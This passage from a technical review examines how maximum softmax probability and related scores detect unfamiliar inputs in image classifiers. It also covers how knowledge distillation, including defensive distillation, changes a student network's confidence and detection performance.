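MSP can also fail because familiar inputs score too low. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes receives a photograph of a dog that could belong to any of four similar breeds. It gives each of the four a logit of 10 and every other class a logit of 0, so the MSP is only 0.25. An unfamiliar object produces a logit of 8 for one class and 0 for the other 999, which gives an MSP of 0.75. MSP therefore ranks the object as more familiar than the dog. The maximum logit, which is 10 for the dog and 8 for the object, ranks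 them correctly.

Hendrycks and colleagues make this case for the maximum logit. In their tests, switching from MSP to the maximum logit barely changed the average AUROC on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are easy to tell apart (0.901 for MSP and 0.902 for the maximum logit). On Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, the average rose from 0.760 to 0.858. Much of that gain came from artificial images. AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98 against computer-generated blobs, but only from 0.61 to 0.64 against photographs of other kinds of scene.

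Hendrycks and colleagues later tested networks trained on a cleaned version of the larger ImageNet, which has thousands of classes. The unfamiliar images showed species outside those classes. With a ResNet, MSP had an average AUROC of 0.546, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the maximum logit reached 0.632. For six of the ten groups of species, including fish and insects, MSP's AUROC was below 0.5, so an unfamiliar image scored higher than a familiar one more than half the time.

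Bitterwolf and colleagues found many mislabelled familiar images in this set of species. Such images would normally pull AUROC towards 0.5, not below it, so they are unlikely to explain the worst results.

The number of classes can't fully explain the maximum logit's advantage, which varies among networks with the same 1,000 classes. On NINCO, the hand-checked set of unfamiliar images, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the maximum logit had a lower average FPR95 than MSP on all nine networks pretrained only on the larger ImageNet, but on only three of the twelve networks without pretraining. For one vision transformer, the gain came mainly from unfamiliar classes that were already fairly easy to detect, and the maximum logit had no advantage on the hard ones. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that the better score for a network depends on how its features are arranged, which depends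 on its design and training as well as its classes.

### Shared features

A network with 1,000 classes can recognize sea lions using only the features that distinguish them from the other 999 classes. A Galápagos fur seal has most of those features, so networks often label it a sea lion with high confidence.

The difference between the two animals is visible in the photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues gave the fur seal images to a vision transformer trained on the larger ImageNet, where "fur seal" is its own class. The model labelled 92% of them correctly and only 6% as sea lions. Training does not require a network without that class to learn the difference.

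Other scores don't necessarily handle such inputs better than MSP. The strongest detector in the NINCO tests accepted nearly all of the fur seals, 91% of the cat-faced spiders, which networks confuse with barn spiders, and 73% of the chicken quesadillas, which they confuse with burritos. People would also find it hard to tell the spiders apart, but probably not the quesadillas and burritos.

Hein and colleagues' digit classifier was more confident on inputs that looked more like digits. Its average confidence was 0.49 on greyscale photographs, 0.65 on pictures of clothing and 0.82 on handwritten letters. MSP's AUROC fell in the same order, from 0.996 to 0.972 to 0.883. Letters consist of the same pen strokes as digits, and a handwritten O may be indistinguishable from a zero, so any detector given only the image will make some errors on letters.

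### Inputs designed to get high confidence

The inputs so far came from ordinary image collections or simple noise, but it is also possible to search for inputs that a network classifies with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, optimized images for high confidence and obtained static and abstract patterns that people could not recognize. A digit classifier identified them as digits with a median confidence of 99.99%. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the median confidence on the abstract patterns was 88%, about the same as on natural photographs.

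Many of these patterns contained a few of the features that distinguish the class. One that AlexNet labelled a baseball had red stitching on a white background, and one it labelled a starfish combined the orange of the animal with the blue of water. Much as with the fur seal, the network needed those features but not the rest of the object. Many of the images repeated one pattern, and removing the extra copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly.

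The search was least successful for dogs and cats, which ImageNet divides into many classes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned these animals better because it had seen more images of them. Their other explanation is that an image resembling one breed also resembled several others, so softmax divided the probability among them. If the second explanation is right, having many similar classes lowers confidence on some unfamiliar inputs as well as on familiar ones.

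Nguyen and colleagues added the deceptive images to the digit classifier's training data as an extra class and trained a new network, but they could still find new images that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining. Some images also fooled a second network with a different design, so an attacker may not need access to the exact network in use.

Networks newer than AlexNet have the same weakness. Hein and colleagues altered noise images to raise the confidence of four ordinarily trained networks. All four networks reached an average confidence of 1.000 on the altered noise. MSP's AUROC was between 0.000 and 0.035, so almost every altered noise image scored higher than almost every real one. Reversing the score would not help, because the detector would then accept ordinary unfamiliar inputs and reject familiar ones.

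Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, report that leading detectors are still highly susceptible to attacks that make an unfamiliar input look familiar, or make a familiar one look unfamiliar so that the system rejects it. Stoica and colleagues found that two earlier detectors based on small changes to the input each resisted one kind of attack but not the other. Their method scores many noisy copies of an input, takes the median, and raises the score of inputs that already look familiar if the copies agree. Under attack, its AUROC was up to 0.40 higher than that of previous methods. The choice of how much noise to add involves a tradeoff between performance under attack and performance on unaltered inputs.

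Attacks on familiar images can also defeat MSP. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether MSP could separate clean images from slightly altered attack images of the same known classes. When the changes were limited to 2/255 of the brightness range, MSP's AUROC was 0.37, so the attacked images tended to get higher confidence than the clean ones. A score that checks whether the prediction survives mild changes, such as a small rotation or blur, reached 0.83. An attacker who takes this check into account can evade it, though far fewer attacks then succeed. The check is a poor replacement for MSP when there is no attacker, because it was worse at finding ordinary misclassified images on every type of network, and on one group of networks it needed 8 to 15 times as much computation.

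Some training methods provide mathematical guarantees instead of relying on tests against known attacks. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) describes networks with a guaranteed limit on their confidence for many unfamiliar images, even if an attacker alters them. One of these networks separated letters from digits better than earlier methods, although it had seen no letters in training. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines such a guarantee with high accuracy and also protects against the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved occurs far from the training data. For each unfamiliar image, the guarantee against attack covers only changes up to a fixed size.

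An ordinary classifier's MSP has no such guarantee, so it is unsuitable as a security measure. Standard benchmarks measure AUROC on inputs that nobody chose to fool the detector, so the score doesn't predict how the detector will perform when someone benefits from getting an input accepted.

### Why softmax confidence works at all

If MSP contained no information about unfamiliarity, its AUROC would be about 0.5. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) point out that it is usually between 0.75 and 0.99 on common image benchmarks, and that methods meant to improve on MSP typically add only 0.01 to 0.05. The researchers attribute MSP's success to two tendencies of trained networks, one in how the classes are arranged and one in the features that unfamiliar inputs produce.

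The last layer of a network has one weight vector for each class. A class's logit is the length of its weight vector, times the length of the input's feature vector, times the cosine of the angle between them, plus a constant that tends to be small. Pearce and colleagues show that the training loss is lowest when the weight vectors have equal lengths and point as far away from one another as possible. For K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two weight vectors is then −1/(K − 1), so with three classes the angle is 120°. The team found roughly this arrangement in trained networks, although related classes, such as dog breeds, were somewhat closer together.

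With three classes and weight arrows of length 1, a feature arrow of length 6 that points straight at the first class gives the logits (6, −3, −3) and an MSP of 0.9998. Shrinking the feature arrow to length 1 changes the logits to (1, −0.5, −0.5) and lowers the MSP to 0.69. Keeping its length at 6 but pointing it halfway between the first two classes gives the logits (3, 3, −6) and an MSP of 0.50. Weak features or an unusual combination of features therefore lower the MSP.

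Unfamiliar inputs tend to produce such features because a deep network filters out whatever doesn't help it separate its classes. An image of a shirt contains few of the strokes that a digit classifier responds to, and rarely in combinations that form a digit. To test this, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on tiny black-and-white digits and gave it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns it most confidently classified as each digit were noisy but contained recognizable traces of that digit.

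The arrangement of the classes' weight vectors also affected how well a network detected unfamiliar inputs. Pearce and colleagues trained several small networks on three digits, with the weight vectors either fixed in various positions or learned, and used pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. All the networks classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but AUROC was high only when the vectors were evenly spread or learned.

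Pearce and colleagues accept the theorem about ReLU networks but doubt that it matters much for images. They argue that plots with two input dimensions make it look alarming because almost the only way for a point to be unusual there is to be far from the training data, and the network has no complex features to filter. In real images, pixel values are limited, and brightening a digit's pixels doesn't change the fact that it is a digit.

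Hein and colleagues' results support this reply only in part. On noise images that were neither enlarged nor attacked, MSP's AUROC was 0.998 for the digit classifier and 0.943 for the network trained on house numbers, as expected if the filtering explanation is right. But it was 0.827 for CIFAR-10 and only 0.672 for CIFAR-100, so the filter apparently works much worse when the classes are numerous and varied. The clipped noise images also show that a network can be highly confident about meaningless inputs even when their pixel values are within the normal range.

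### Which failures matter most

Pearce and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of failure worsens detection on ordinary benchmarks. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of five small image sets and used the other four as unfamiliar data. Their main comparison used the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which measures how evenly the probability is spread and did slightly better than MSP. Its average AUROC was 0.884, compared with 0.926 for a second detector that estimated how common an input's last-layer features were among the training data.

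The second detector can detect features that lie outside the training data even when softmax is confident about them. Pearce and colleagues therefore attribute the difference of 0.042 to softmax being too confident about such features. They attribute the remaining 0.074 to overlap, where a familiar and an unfamiliar input produce the same features, so no score that uses only the last layer can separate them.

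| Training data | Loss from softmax | Loss from overlapping features |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Clothing | 0.097 | 0.015 |
| House numbers | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.020 | 0.175 |

On average, overlap accounts for more of the loss than softmax does, but softmax accounts for most of it on digits and clothing. These estimates assume that the second detector accurately measures how common the features are. Any error it makes counts as overlap, so overlap's true share may be smaller and softmax's larger.

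If overlap is the main problem, better features should help more than a better score. Pearce and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet, adapted it to one of five tasks, such as classifying satellite images or flowers, and found that it detected images from the other four almost perfectly, with an average AUROC of 0.990 for MSP. However, these tasks had little in common. On NINCO, which includes difficult classes such as fur seals and doughnuts, MSP still accepted about half of the unfamiliar images even with the best pretrained networks.

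Pearce and colleagues limit their conclusions to unrelated image sets and do not cover attacks or calibration. They also studied only data whose classes are clearly distinct. If a network has learned from ambiguous digits, it should assign probabilities of about 0.5 each to 1 and 7 when it sees a shape halfway between them. An unfamiliar input then needs an even lower MSP to stand out. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) describes an experiment with such ambiguous data, in which the softmax entropy of unfamiliar inputs was arbitrary and could not separate them from familiar ones.

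## What does distillation make a student copy?

Distillation trains a student to reproduce its teacher's probabilities on the training inputs at a chosen temperature. At a temperature of 1, an accurate teacher's probabilities give little information beyond the correct label. A higher temperature gives more weight to the differences among the wrong classes. The loss doesn't set the overall level of the student's logits, and it has no term for unfamiliar inputs. Even on familiar inputs, students often match their teachers only loosely.

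### What the soft targets contain

Suppose a teacher classifies photographs as cat, dog or horse. It gives a clear photograph of a cat the logits (10, 4, 0) and a less clear one the logits (6, 4, 0). The soft targets are then:

| Photograph | Targets at T = 1 | Targets at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.997, 0.002, 0.000 | 0.77, 0.17, 0.06 |
| Less clear | 0.88, 0.12, 0.00 | 0.55, 0.33, 0.12 |

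At T = 1, the targets for the clear photograph are almost the same as the ordinary label, which is 1 for "cat" and 0 for the other classes. The teacher's logits show that this cat looks more like a dog than like a horse, but the dog and horse probabilities are too small to affect the student's training much. At T = 4, the difference between them is large enough to affect it.

Hinton and colleagues describe the same problem with handwritten digits. For one image of a 2, a teacher might assign a probability of one in a million to 3 and one in a billion to 7, and for another image of a 2, the reverse. These ratios show which digits each 2 resembles, but at T = 1 they have almost no influence on the loss.

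The effect is easy to see in the gradient, which Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, work out for T = 1. For a wrong class k, the loss changes with the student's logit at the rate

sₖ − α · tₖ

where sₖ and tₖ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for that class, and α is the weight on the teacher's term. In ordinary training the rate is just sₖ. With α = 0.9, the teacher changes the rate for "dog" by 0.002 on the clear photograph and by 0.11 on the less clear one. If every training photograph were as clear as the first, distillation at T = 1 would be nearly identical to ordinary training.

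What the student copies depends on how closely the teacher fits the student's training images, which can be very different from the teacher's accuracy on new ones. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 teacher on Tiny ImageNet that classified 99.98% of the training images correctly but only 60.5% of the test images. Its average training loss was 0.0014, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.999 for the correct class, so its soft targets were almost the same as ordinary labels.

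They then trained students of the same design, some with the teacher and some without. Students trained without the teacher chose a different class from it on 15.3% of test images, compared with 15.1% for those that relied on it most, so distillation had almost no effect on disagreement. A second teacher, trained on randomly altered photographs, fitted its training data less closely, with a loss of 0.67, but was more accurate on new images. Distillation from this teacher reduced disagreement from 19.6% to 13.6%.

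Abbasi likewise found that a student distilled at T = 1 from a teacher with 96% accuracy was indistinguishable from a directly trained one. Raising the temperature can make such a teacher's targets more informative, but very high temperatures make them almost uniform. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) report that a CIFAR-10 network's average top probability was 0.72 at T = 1, 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40. An even spread over the ten classes would give 0.10.

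### Matching the logits

At very high temperatures, distillation trains the student to match the teacher's logits directly. Hinton and colleagues show this from the gradient of the soft-target term. Let sₖ and tₖ be the probabilities at temperature T computed from the student's logits zₖ and the teacher's logits vₖ. Before the term is multiplied by T², its gradient with respect to zₖ is (sₖ − tₖ) / T.

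When T is much larger than the logits, exp(zₖ / T) is approximately 1 + zₖ / T. If each network's logits also average zero for each input, the rate becomes approximately

(zₖ − vₖ) / (N · T²)

where N is the number of classes. Multiplying by T² leaves (zₖ − vₖ) / N, which is the gradient of a squared difference between the logits. If the logits don't average zero, the same result holds after subtracting each network's own average.

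At lower temperatures, some errors in the logits increase the loss much more than others. Suppose the teacher's logits are again (10, 4, 0). One student outputs (6, 4, 0), so its logit for "cat" is too low by 4. Another outputs (10, 4, −4), so its logit for "horse" is too low by 4. The table shows the soft-target loss for each, including the factor of T², and the student's maximum softmax probability (MSP) at T = 1.

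| Student's logits | Loss at T = 1 | Loss at T = 4 | High-temperature limit | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4, 0) | 0.12 | 1.66 | 1.78 | 0.88 |
| (10, 4, −4) | 0.0001 | 0.36 | 1.78 | 0.9975 |

The teacher's MSP is 0.9975. The error in the logit for "horse" barely changes the MSP and adds almost nothing to the loss at T = 1. The error for "cat" lowers the MSP to 0.88, but in the high-temperature limit both errors add exactly the same amount to the loss. A high temperature therefore trains the student partly to match logit differences that barely affect MSP. If the student is too small to match everything, this could leave larger errors in the differences that MSP does depend on.

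Hinton and colleagues point out that the teacher's lowest logits may be mostly noise, because its training barely constrains them, but may also contain useful information, so it isn't clear in advance whether a student should copy them. In their digit experiments, students with at least 300 units in each of two hidden layers did about equally well at every temperature above 8, while students with only 30 units per layer did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) also suggests a moderate temperature, such as 4, so that a small student can concentrate on the classes to which the teacher assigns the highest probabilities.

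Mason-Williams and colleagues tested the effect of temperature on a small language model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's works. The student was half as wide as its teacher. They measured how often the two networks disagreed about the most likely character and how often their full rankings had different characters at the same position.

| Training | Disagreement on top character | Disagreement across full ranking |
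|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 25.2% | 91.5% |
| Distilled, T = 1 | 21.4% | 91.1% |
| Distilled, T = 2 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
| Distilled, T = 4 | 24.5% | 87.6% |

In experiments by Mason-Williams and colleagues, raising the temperature reduced the student's agreement with the teacher on the top character but improved agreement on the full ranking. One would expect that improvement if a higher temperature gives more weight to the unlikely classes. Their conclusion that higher temperatures transfer less from the teacher therefore holds for the top character but not for the full ranking. Their formula for the loss omits the factor of T², although a later passage says it is included. If the experiments left it out, some of the decline at high temperatures came from giving the teacher's term less weight.

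These results seem to conflict with Abbasi's, where a student copied something specific to its teacher at T = 4 but not at T = 1. The results probably differ because the teachers did. The Shakespeare teacher predicted only about 72% of its training characters correctly, so its targets were already soft at T = 1. Abbasi's teacher was much more certain, so its targets conveyed little more than the label until a higher temperature softened them.

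### Temperature and the order of inputs

A student trained at T = 4 normally runs at T = 1, which can change how MSP ranks inputs. For example, an input with logits (3, 2.2, −10) has a lower MSP than one with logits (3, 1.4, 1.4) at T = 1 (0.69 versus 0.71), but a higher one at T = 4 (0.54 versus 0.43).

The order changes because MSP depends on different gaps at different temperatures. At low temperatures, the gap between the two highest logits matters most, and it is 0.8 for the first input and 1.6 for the second. At high temperatures, MSP ranks inputs by the gap between the highest logit and the average of all the others, which is 6.9 for the first input and 1.6 for the second. This average gap is also a detection score called LogitGap, which Denipitiyage and colleagues use as their main score.

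If the student copied every gap exactly, it would rank inputs as the teacher does at any temperature. But a small error at the training temperature can matter more at T = 1. Suppose the student outputs (3, 2, −10) for the first input, so its second logit is 0.2 too low. At T = 4, its MSP rises only from 0.54 to 0.55, and the two inputs stay in the same order. At T = 1, its MSP rises from 0.69 to 0.73, which moves it above the second input's 0.71. A low distillation loss at T = 4 therefore doesn't guarantee that the student's MSPs at T = 1 will be in the same order as the teacher's.

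### What the loss leaves free

For each input, the student can add any constant to all its logits without changing the loss. The table shows a student that matches the teacher's probabilities exactly on the two cat photographs, at every temperature.

| Network and photograph | Logits | MSP | LogitGap | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, clear | (10, 4, 0) | 0.997 | 8 | 10 | 10.00 |
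| Teacher, less clear | (6, 4, 0) | 0.88 | 4 | 6 | 6.13 |
| Student, clear | (5, −1, −5) | 0.997 | 8 | 5 | 5.00 |
| Student, less clear | (9, 7, 3) | 0.88 | 4 | 9 | 9.13 |

The student has the same MSP and LogitGap as the teacher for both photographs. But the clear photograph ranks as more familiar than the other by the teacher's maximum logit and energy score, and as less familiar by the student's.

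In practice, the way a network computes its logits removes some of this freedom. The average logit depends on the average of the class weight vectors in the last layer. The teacher's and the student's probabilities each sum to 1, so the gradients for the class vectors sum to zero, and plain gradient descent never moves their average. The average logit can still change with the input's features. A reversal as large as the one in the table is probably rare, but smaller differences between the teacher's and the student's energy scores can arise even when their probabilities match.

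The other large gap in the loss is that it covers only the training inputs. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, describes distillation as a "lossy projection" of the teacher. The student learns to match one measured output on one set of inputs, and a good match there doesn't imply a match in other respects or on other inputs. Wang therefore argues that researchers should measure the abilities that matter for a student's intended use, rather than assume that a student with its teacher's accuracy has kept them.

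A student can still apply what it learns to inputs unlike those it trained on. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from a student's training images, although the teacher had learned from 3s and its soft targets still included a probability for that class. The student correctly classified about 87% of the 3s in the test set. Most of its errors occurred because its bias for "3", the constant it adds to that class's logit, was much too low. When they raised the bias by 3.5, the increase that worked best on the test set, the student classified 98.6% of the 3s correctly.

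The student had thus learned to recognize 3s from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits, but not how confident to be about 3s. Since the teacher had been trained on 3s, the experiment doesn't show what a student does with inputs unfamiliar to both networks.

An obvious remedy is to train the student to copy the teacher's outputs on unfamiliar images too. Stanton and colleagues tried this with random noise and with images from another source. Both produced a worse student than ordinary distillation did on every measure they used, including agreement with the teacher. But they measured agreement only on familiar test images, so the student may still have matched its teacher better on unfamiliar ones.

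### How closely students match their teachers

Stanton and colleagues distinguish a student's accuracy from its fidelity, which is how closely it reproduces its teacher's predictions. They measure fidelity by how often the two networks choose the same class and by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their probabilities. In their main experiments, the students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, so any mismatch between student and teacher couldn't come from a conflict between those probabilities and the true labels.

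A student can copy its teacher closely on an easy task. A teacher trained on only 200 handwritten digits had an accuracy of about 85%. A student of the same design, trained on the teacher's outputs for a much larger set of handwritten characters, chose the same class as the teacher on more than 99% of test digits, including digits the teacher got wrong.

Students matched their teachers much less closely on CIFAR-100. When Stanton and colleagues distilled a ResNet-56 into another ResNet-56, student and teacher agreed on fewer than 80% of test images, even with 50,000 artificial images added to the student's training data. With an ensemble of five networks as the teacher, agreement was 84.5% with standard training at T = 4 and 86% with the best of many ways of altering the training images.

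Even these figures overstate how much the students copied, because two accurate networks agree on many images simply by both being right. To separate this effect from copying, Stanton and colleagues also distilled students from a different teacher and compared them with the first teacher. In many cases, these students agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

Students with the same design as their teachers also failed to match them, so small size can't be the main reason for the mismatch. Stanton and colleagues found that the students often didn't match the teacher even on their training images. For a smaller network, ResNet-20, agreement on those images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000.

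They then tried starting the student partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, the trained student matched the teacher poorly. At 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%. So a student that matched the teacher almost perfectly existed, but training from an ordinary starting point didn't find it.

The students' probabilities matched the teacher's no better than their predicted classes did. The ResNet-20 students agreed with the teacher on 77% of test images, and the average divergence between their probabilities was 0.84. Roughly speaking, when the teacher gave a class a high probability, the student's probability for that class was typically lower by a factor of 2.3. Differences of this size can easily change how the student ranks inputs by MSP.

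Matching the teacher loosely doesn't always hurt a student's accuracy. In the ResNet-56 experiment, the student trained on only the original images was more accurate than its teacher, and its accuracy fell as it matched the teacher more closely. When the teacher was an ensemble, higher fidelity tended to improve accuracy, and the student with the highest fidelity was always the best calibrated. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that the benefit of distillation rose with fidelity even when teacher and student had the same design, particularly on small datasets, though fidelity never reached 100%.

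An improvement in accuracy also doesn't prove that the student has copied its teacher. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained some students with the same loss but replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class. With the second Tiny ImageNet teacher, the best of these students reached 65.7% accuracy, compared with 64.4% for the best distilled students and 64.0% for those trained on labels alone. On the full ImageNet, distillation helped more than equal probabilities did. A ResNet-18 student reached 70.3% with a ResNet-50 teacher, 68.4% with equal probabilities and 68.0% with labels alone.

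When students did copy their teachers, they copied mistakes more than correct answers. With the second Tiny ImageNet teacher, distillation raised agreement by about 12 percentage points on images the teacher had misclassified, and by much less on the others. Part of this difference is expected, because a network trained without the teacher already agrees with it on most of the images the teacher classifies correctly, so agreement on those images has little room to rise.

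Another experiment shows more directly that a student can learn a specific mistake. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a teacher on Shakespeare text in which every "the" had been changed to "tha", then tested students on text that stopped after "th". Students trained without this teacher completed it as "tha" about 106 times on average, as did students trained with the lowest weight on the teacher. Students trained with a high weight on the teacher did so about 436 times, close to the teacher's own 454.

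None of these studies compared teachers and students on unfamiliar inputs. Their results suggest that a student's confidence on such inputs could differ a lot from its teacher's, but they don't show whether the difference makes detection better or worse.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, an early security method, shows how training at one temperature and running at another can make MSP useless. Papernot and colleagues proposed it to protect networks against small input changes designed to mislead them. The teacher and the student have the same design because the aim is security rather than compression. The engineer trains the teacher at a high temperature, trains the student on the teacher's soft targets at the same temperature, and then runs the student at T = 1. On handwritten digits, this reduced one attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45%.

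In ordinary distillation, the teacher trains at T = 1, and the higher temperature applies only when the student learns from the teacher. A student that matches the teacher therefore has logits of a normal size. In defensive distillation, the teacher also trains at the high temperature. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains that a network whose logits are divided by T during training learns to make them about T times larger. In an experiment at T = 100, the absolute values of a network's logits summed to 5.8 on average without defensive distillation and to 482 with it.

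With logits this large, softmax saturates, giving one class a probability of almost exactly 1. Multiplying the logits of the two cat photographs by 100 gives (1000, 400, 0) and (600, 400, 0). At T = 100, the MSPs are still 0.997 and 0.88. At T = 1, both differ from 1 by less than 10⁻⁸⁰, so they round to exactly 1 in standard number formats, and MSP can no longer rank the two photographs.

Papernot and colleagues had noticed that confidence rose with the training temperature and considered this a benefit. They averaged the confidence of a CIFAR-10 network over all test images, counting wrong answers as zero. The average was 71.85% for a network distilled at T = 1 and 81.06% for one distilled at T = 20. The second network's accuracy was 81.39%, so its confidence on correct answers must have averaged about 99.6%.

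The defence also depended on saturation. The attack uses gradients to find the pixels that most affect the network's output, and these gradients nearly vanish when softmax saturates. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T before applying softmax and made some smaller changes to the attack. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of attempts, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average, so the defence had not made the network more secure. Dividing the logits by T would also restore the differences in MSP between inputs.

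A milder form of saturation can affect ordinary distilled students. Abbasi's result files stored MSP in a 16-bit format that has no values between 0.9995 and 1. This rounded 40% of the scores from a student distilled at T = 4 to exactly 1, and 20% of those from the directly trained student. The teacher had been trained normally, so the student probably copied the large logit gaps of a confident teacher. Inputs with tied scores can't be ranked against each other, so the rounding lowered AUROC most for the most confident networks. Abbasi therefore calculated the main results at full precision.

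## Do distilled image classifiers detect unfamiliar inputs as well?

Distilled image classifiers usually detect unfamiliar inputs at least as well as the same networks trained without a teacher. In one small study, students had about the same AUROC as their teachers. In two larger comparisons of published networks, maximum softmax probability (MSP) worked better on the distilled versions than on ordinary networks of the same size. Neither of these compared students with their teachers, so they don't show how much detection performance an engineer would lose by replacing a large network with a small student.

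### Students of ordinary teachers

Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, trained separate 40-layer networks (WRN-40-2) on house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They then distilled each one into a student with the same design. The unfamiliar images included handwritten digits, clothing, scenes and Tiny ImageNet. Lee and Cheon don't name their detection score, but their experiments follow the published code for an earlier method that uses MSP.

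The teacher and student had similar AUROCs on every set of unfamiliar images. The teacher had the same design as the student and was trained on ordinary labels, so it also served as the directly trained control. Distillation therefore made little difference, whether the student is compared with its teacher or with a directly trained model. Abbasi, by contrast, found that students trained to classify internet traffic did not inherit their teacher's detection quality.

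Similar scores don't prove that the students copied anything, because two networks with the same design and training images would probably have similar AUROCs even if neither had learned from the other. A better test would use a teacher that detects unfamiliar inputs differently from an ordinary network. Lee and Cheon trained several such teachers.

### Teachers trained on outliers

They used a method called outlier exposure, which fine-tunes a classifier on familiar images together with some unfamiliar ones, the outliers. The loss is

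L = CE(y, p(x)) + λ · CE(u, p(x′))

where x is a familiar image with the label y, x′ is an outlier, p is the network's output, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The target u gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, the network therefore learns to give each class a probability of 0.1 on an outlier, which is the lowest possible MSP.

Lee and Cheon fine-tuned CIFAR-10 teachers using handwritten digits, Tiny ImageNet, or both as outliers. They then trained students on the teachers' soft targets for familiar images only. The students' detection performance followed that of their teachers, whichever outliers the teachers were fine-tuned on. A teacher fine-tuned on both kinds and its student each separated all the unfamiliar test sets from the familiar images almost perfectly.

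The table gives the AUROC for a teacher exposed to Tiny ImageNet and for two of its students.

| Unfamiliar images | Teacher | Student with the same design | DenseNet student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.843 | 0.910 | 0.933 |
| Clothing | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.966 |
| House numbers | 0.942 | 0.945 | 0.942 |
| Scenes | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

The DenseNet student has a different design from its teacher and fewer parameters, 1.1 million compared with 2.2 million. Its average AUROC was 0.968 and the teacher's was 0.947, with most of the difference coming from the handwritten digits. This is the study's only result for a student smaller than its teacher. The study doesn't include a DenseNet trained without the teacher, so some of the student's performance may not come from distillation.

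The students must have learned to detect outliers from the teacher's probabilities for familiar images, since they had no other source. Lee and Cheon believe that the probabilities for the wrong classes contain the necessary information. Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognize 3s in a similar way, without being trained on any. But in both experiments the teacher had been trained on the images the student lacked, and Lee and Cheon leave open whether probabilities with this information could be produced without such a teacher.

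The students also recovered the accuracy their teachers had lost through outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning lowered the teacher's accuracy from 76.63% to 75.58% and raised its calibration error from 12.06% to 14.79%. The student's accuracy was 76.80% and its calibration error was 10.61%, both slightly better than the teacher's before fine-tuning.

Lee and Cheon also trained WRN-40-2 with label smoothing, which spreads a little probability evenly over all classes. AUROC fell at every strength they tried, and fell further as the smoothing became stronger, so soft labels alone do not improve detection. On house numbers and CIFAR-10, AUROC dropped sharply once the smoothing exceeded the strength that gave the best calibration. At that strength the network was more accurate than one trained without smoothing, so checking only accuracy and calibration would not have revealed the lower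 AUROC. The teacher's soft targets did not lower AUROC, which suggests that the way they divide probability among the wrong classes matters.

### Eleven levels of difficulty

Galil and colleagues tested far more networks, 525 public ImageNet classifiers, on harder unfamiliar images. Their main comparisons use MSP. They took the unfamiliar images from the larger version of ImageNet and removed classes that overlap with the standard 1,000. For example, they removed "bear" because "brown bear" is a standard class, and "pool table" because photographs of pool tables usually also show pool balls.

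Each remaining class has 200 images. *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2022), an earlier version of the study with 484 classifiers, had 12,563 such classes. The later version filters classes somewhat differently but builds its difficulty levels the same way.

For each classifier, Galil and colleagues average the MSP over 150 images of every unfamiliar class. A class with a high average is hard for that classifier to detect. They sort the classes from lowest to highest average and treat every run of 1,000 neighbouring classes as a group, which gives 11,564 overlapping groups in the earlier version. They then pick 11 evenly spaced groups, from the easiest (level 0) to the hardest (level 10). The AUROC at each level measures how well the classifier's MSP separates 50,000 unfamiliar photographs, the other 50 images of each class in the group,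 from the 50,000 familiar ones in ImageNet's validation set.

Each classifier thus has its own test. This matters because a shared set of hard images can penalize the network used to choose them. ImageNet-O, an earlier collection, contains images chosen because they fooled a ResNet-50, and all the other classifiers in the study did better on it than ResNet-50 did.

The disadvantage is that two classifiers may be tested on different photographs at the same level. Galil and colleagues argue that level 10 still allows a fair comparison. Suppose classifier A has a higher AUROC on its own hardest classes than classifier B has on B's hardest classes. A should do at least as well on B's hardest classes as on its own, so it should also have a higher AUROC than B there. The argument assumes that the classes with the highest average MSP are also those with the lowest AUROC, which is only approximately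 true. A mirrored argument works for level 0, but neither applies to the levels in between.

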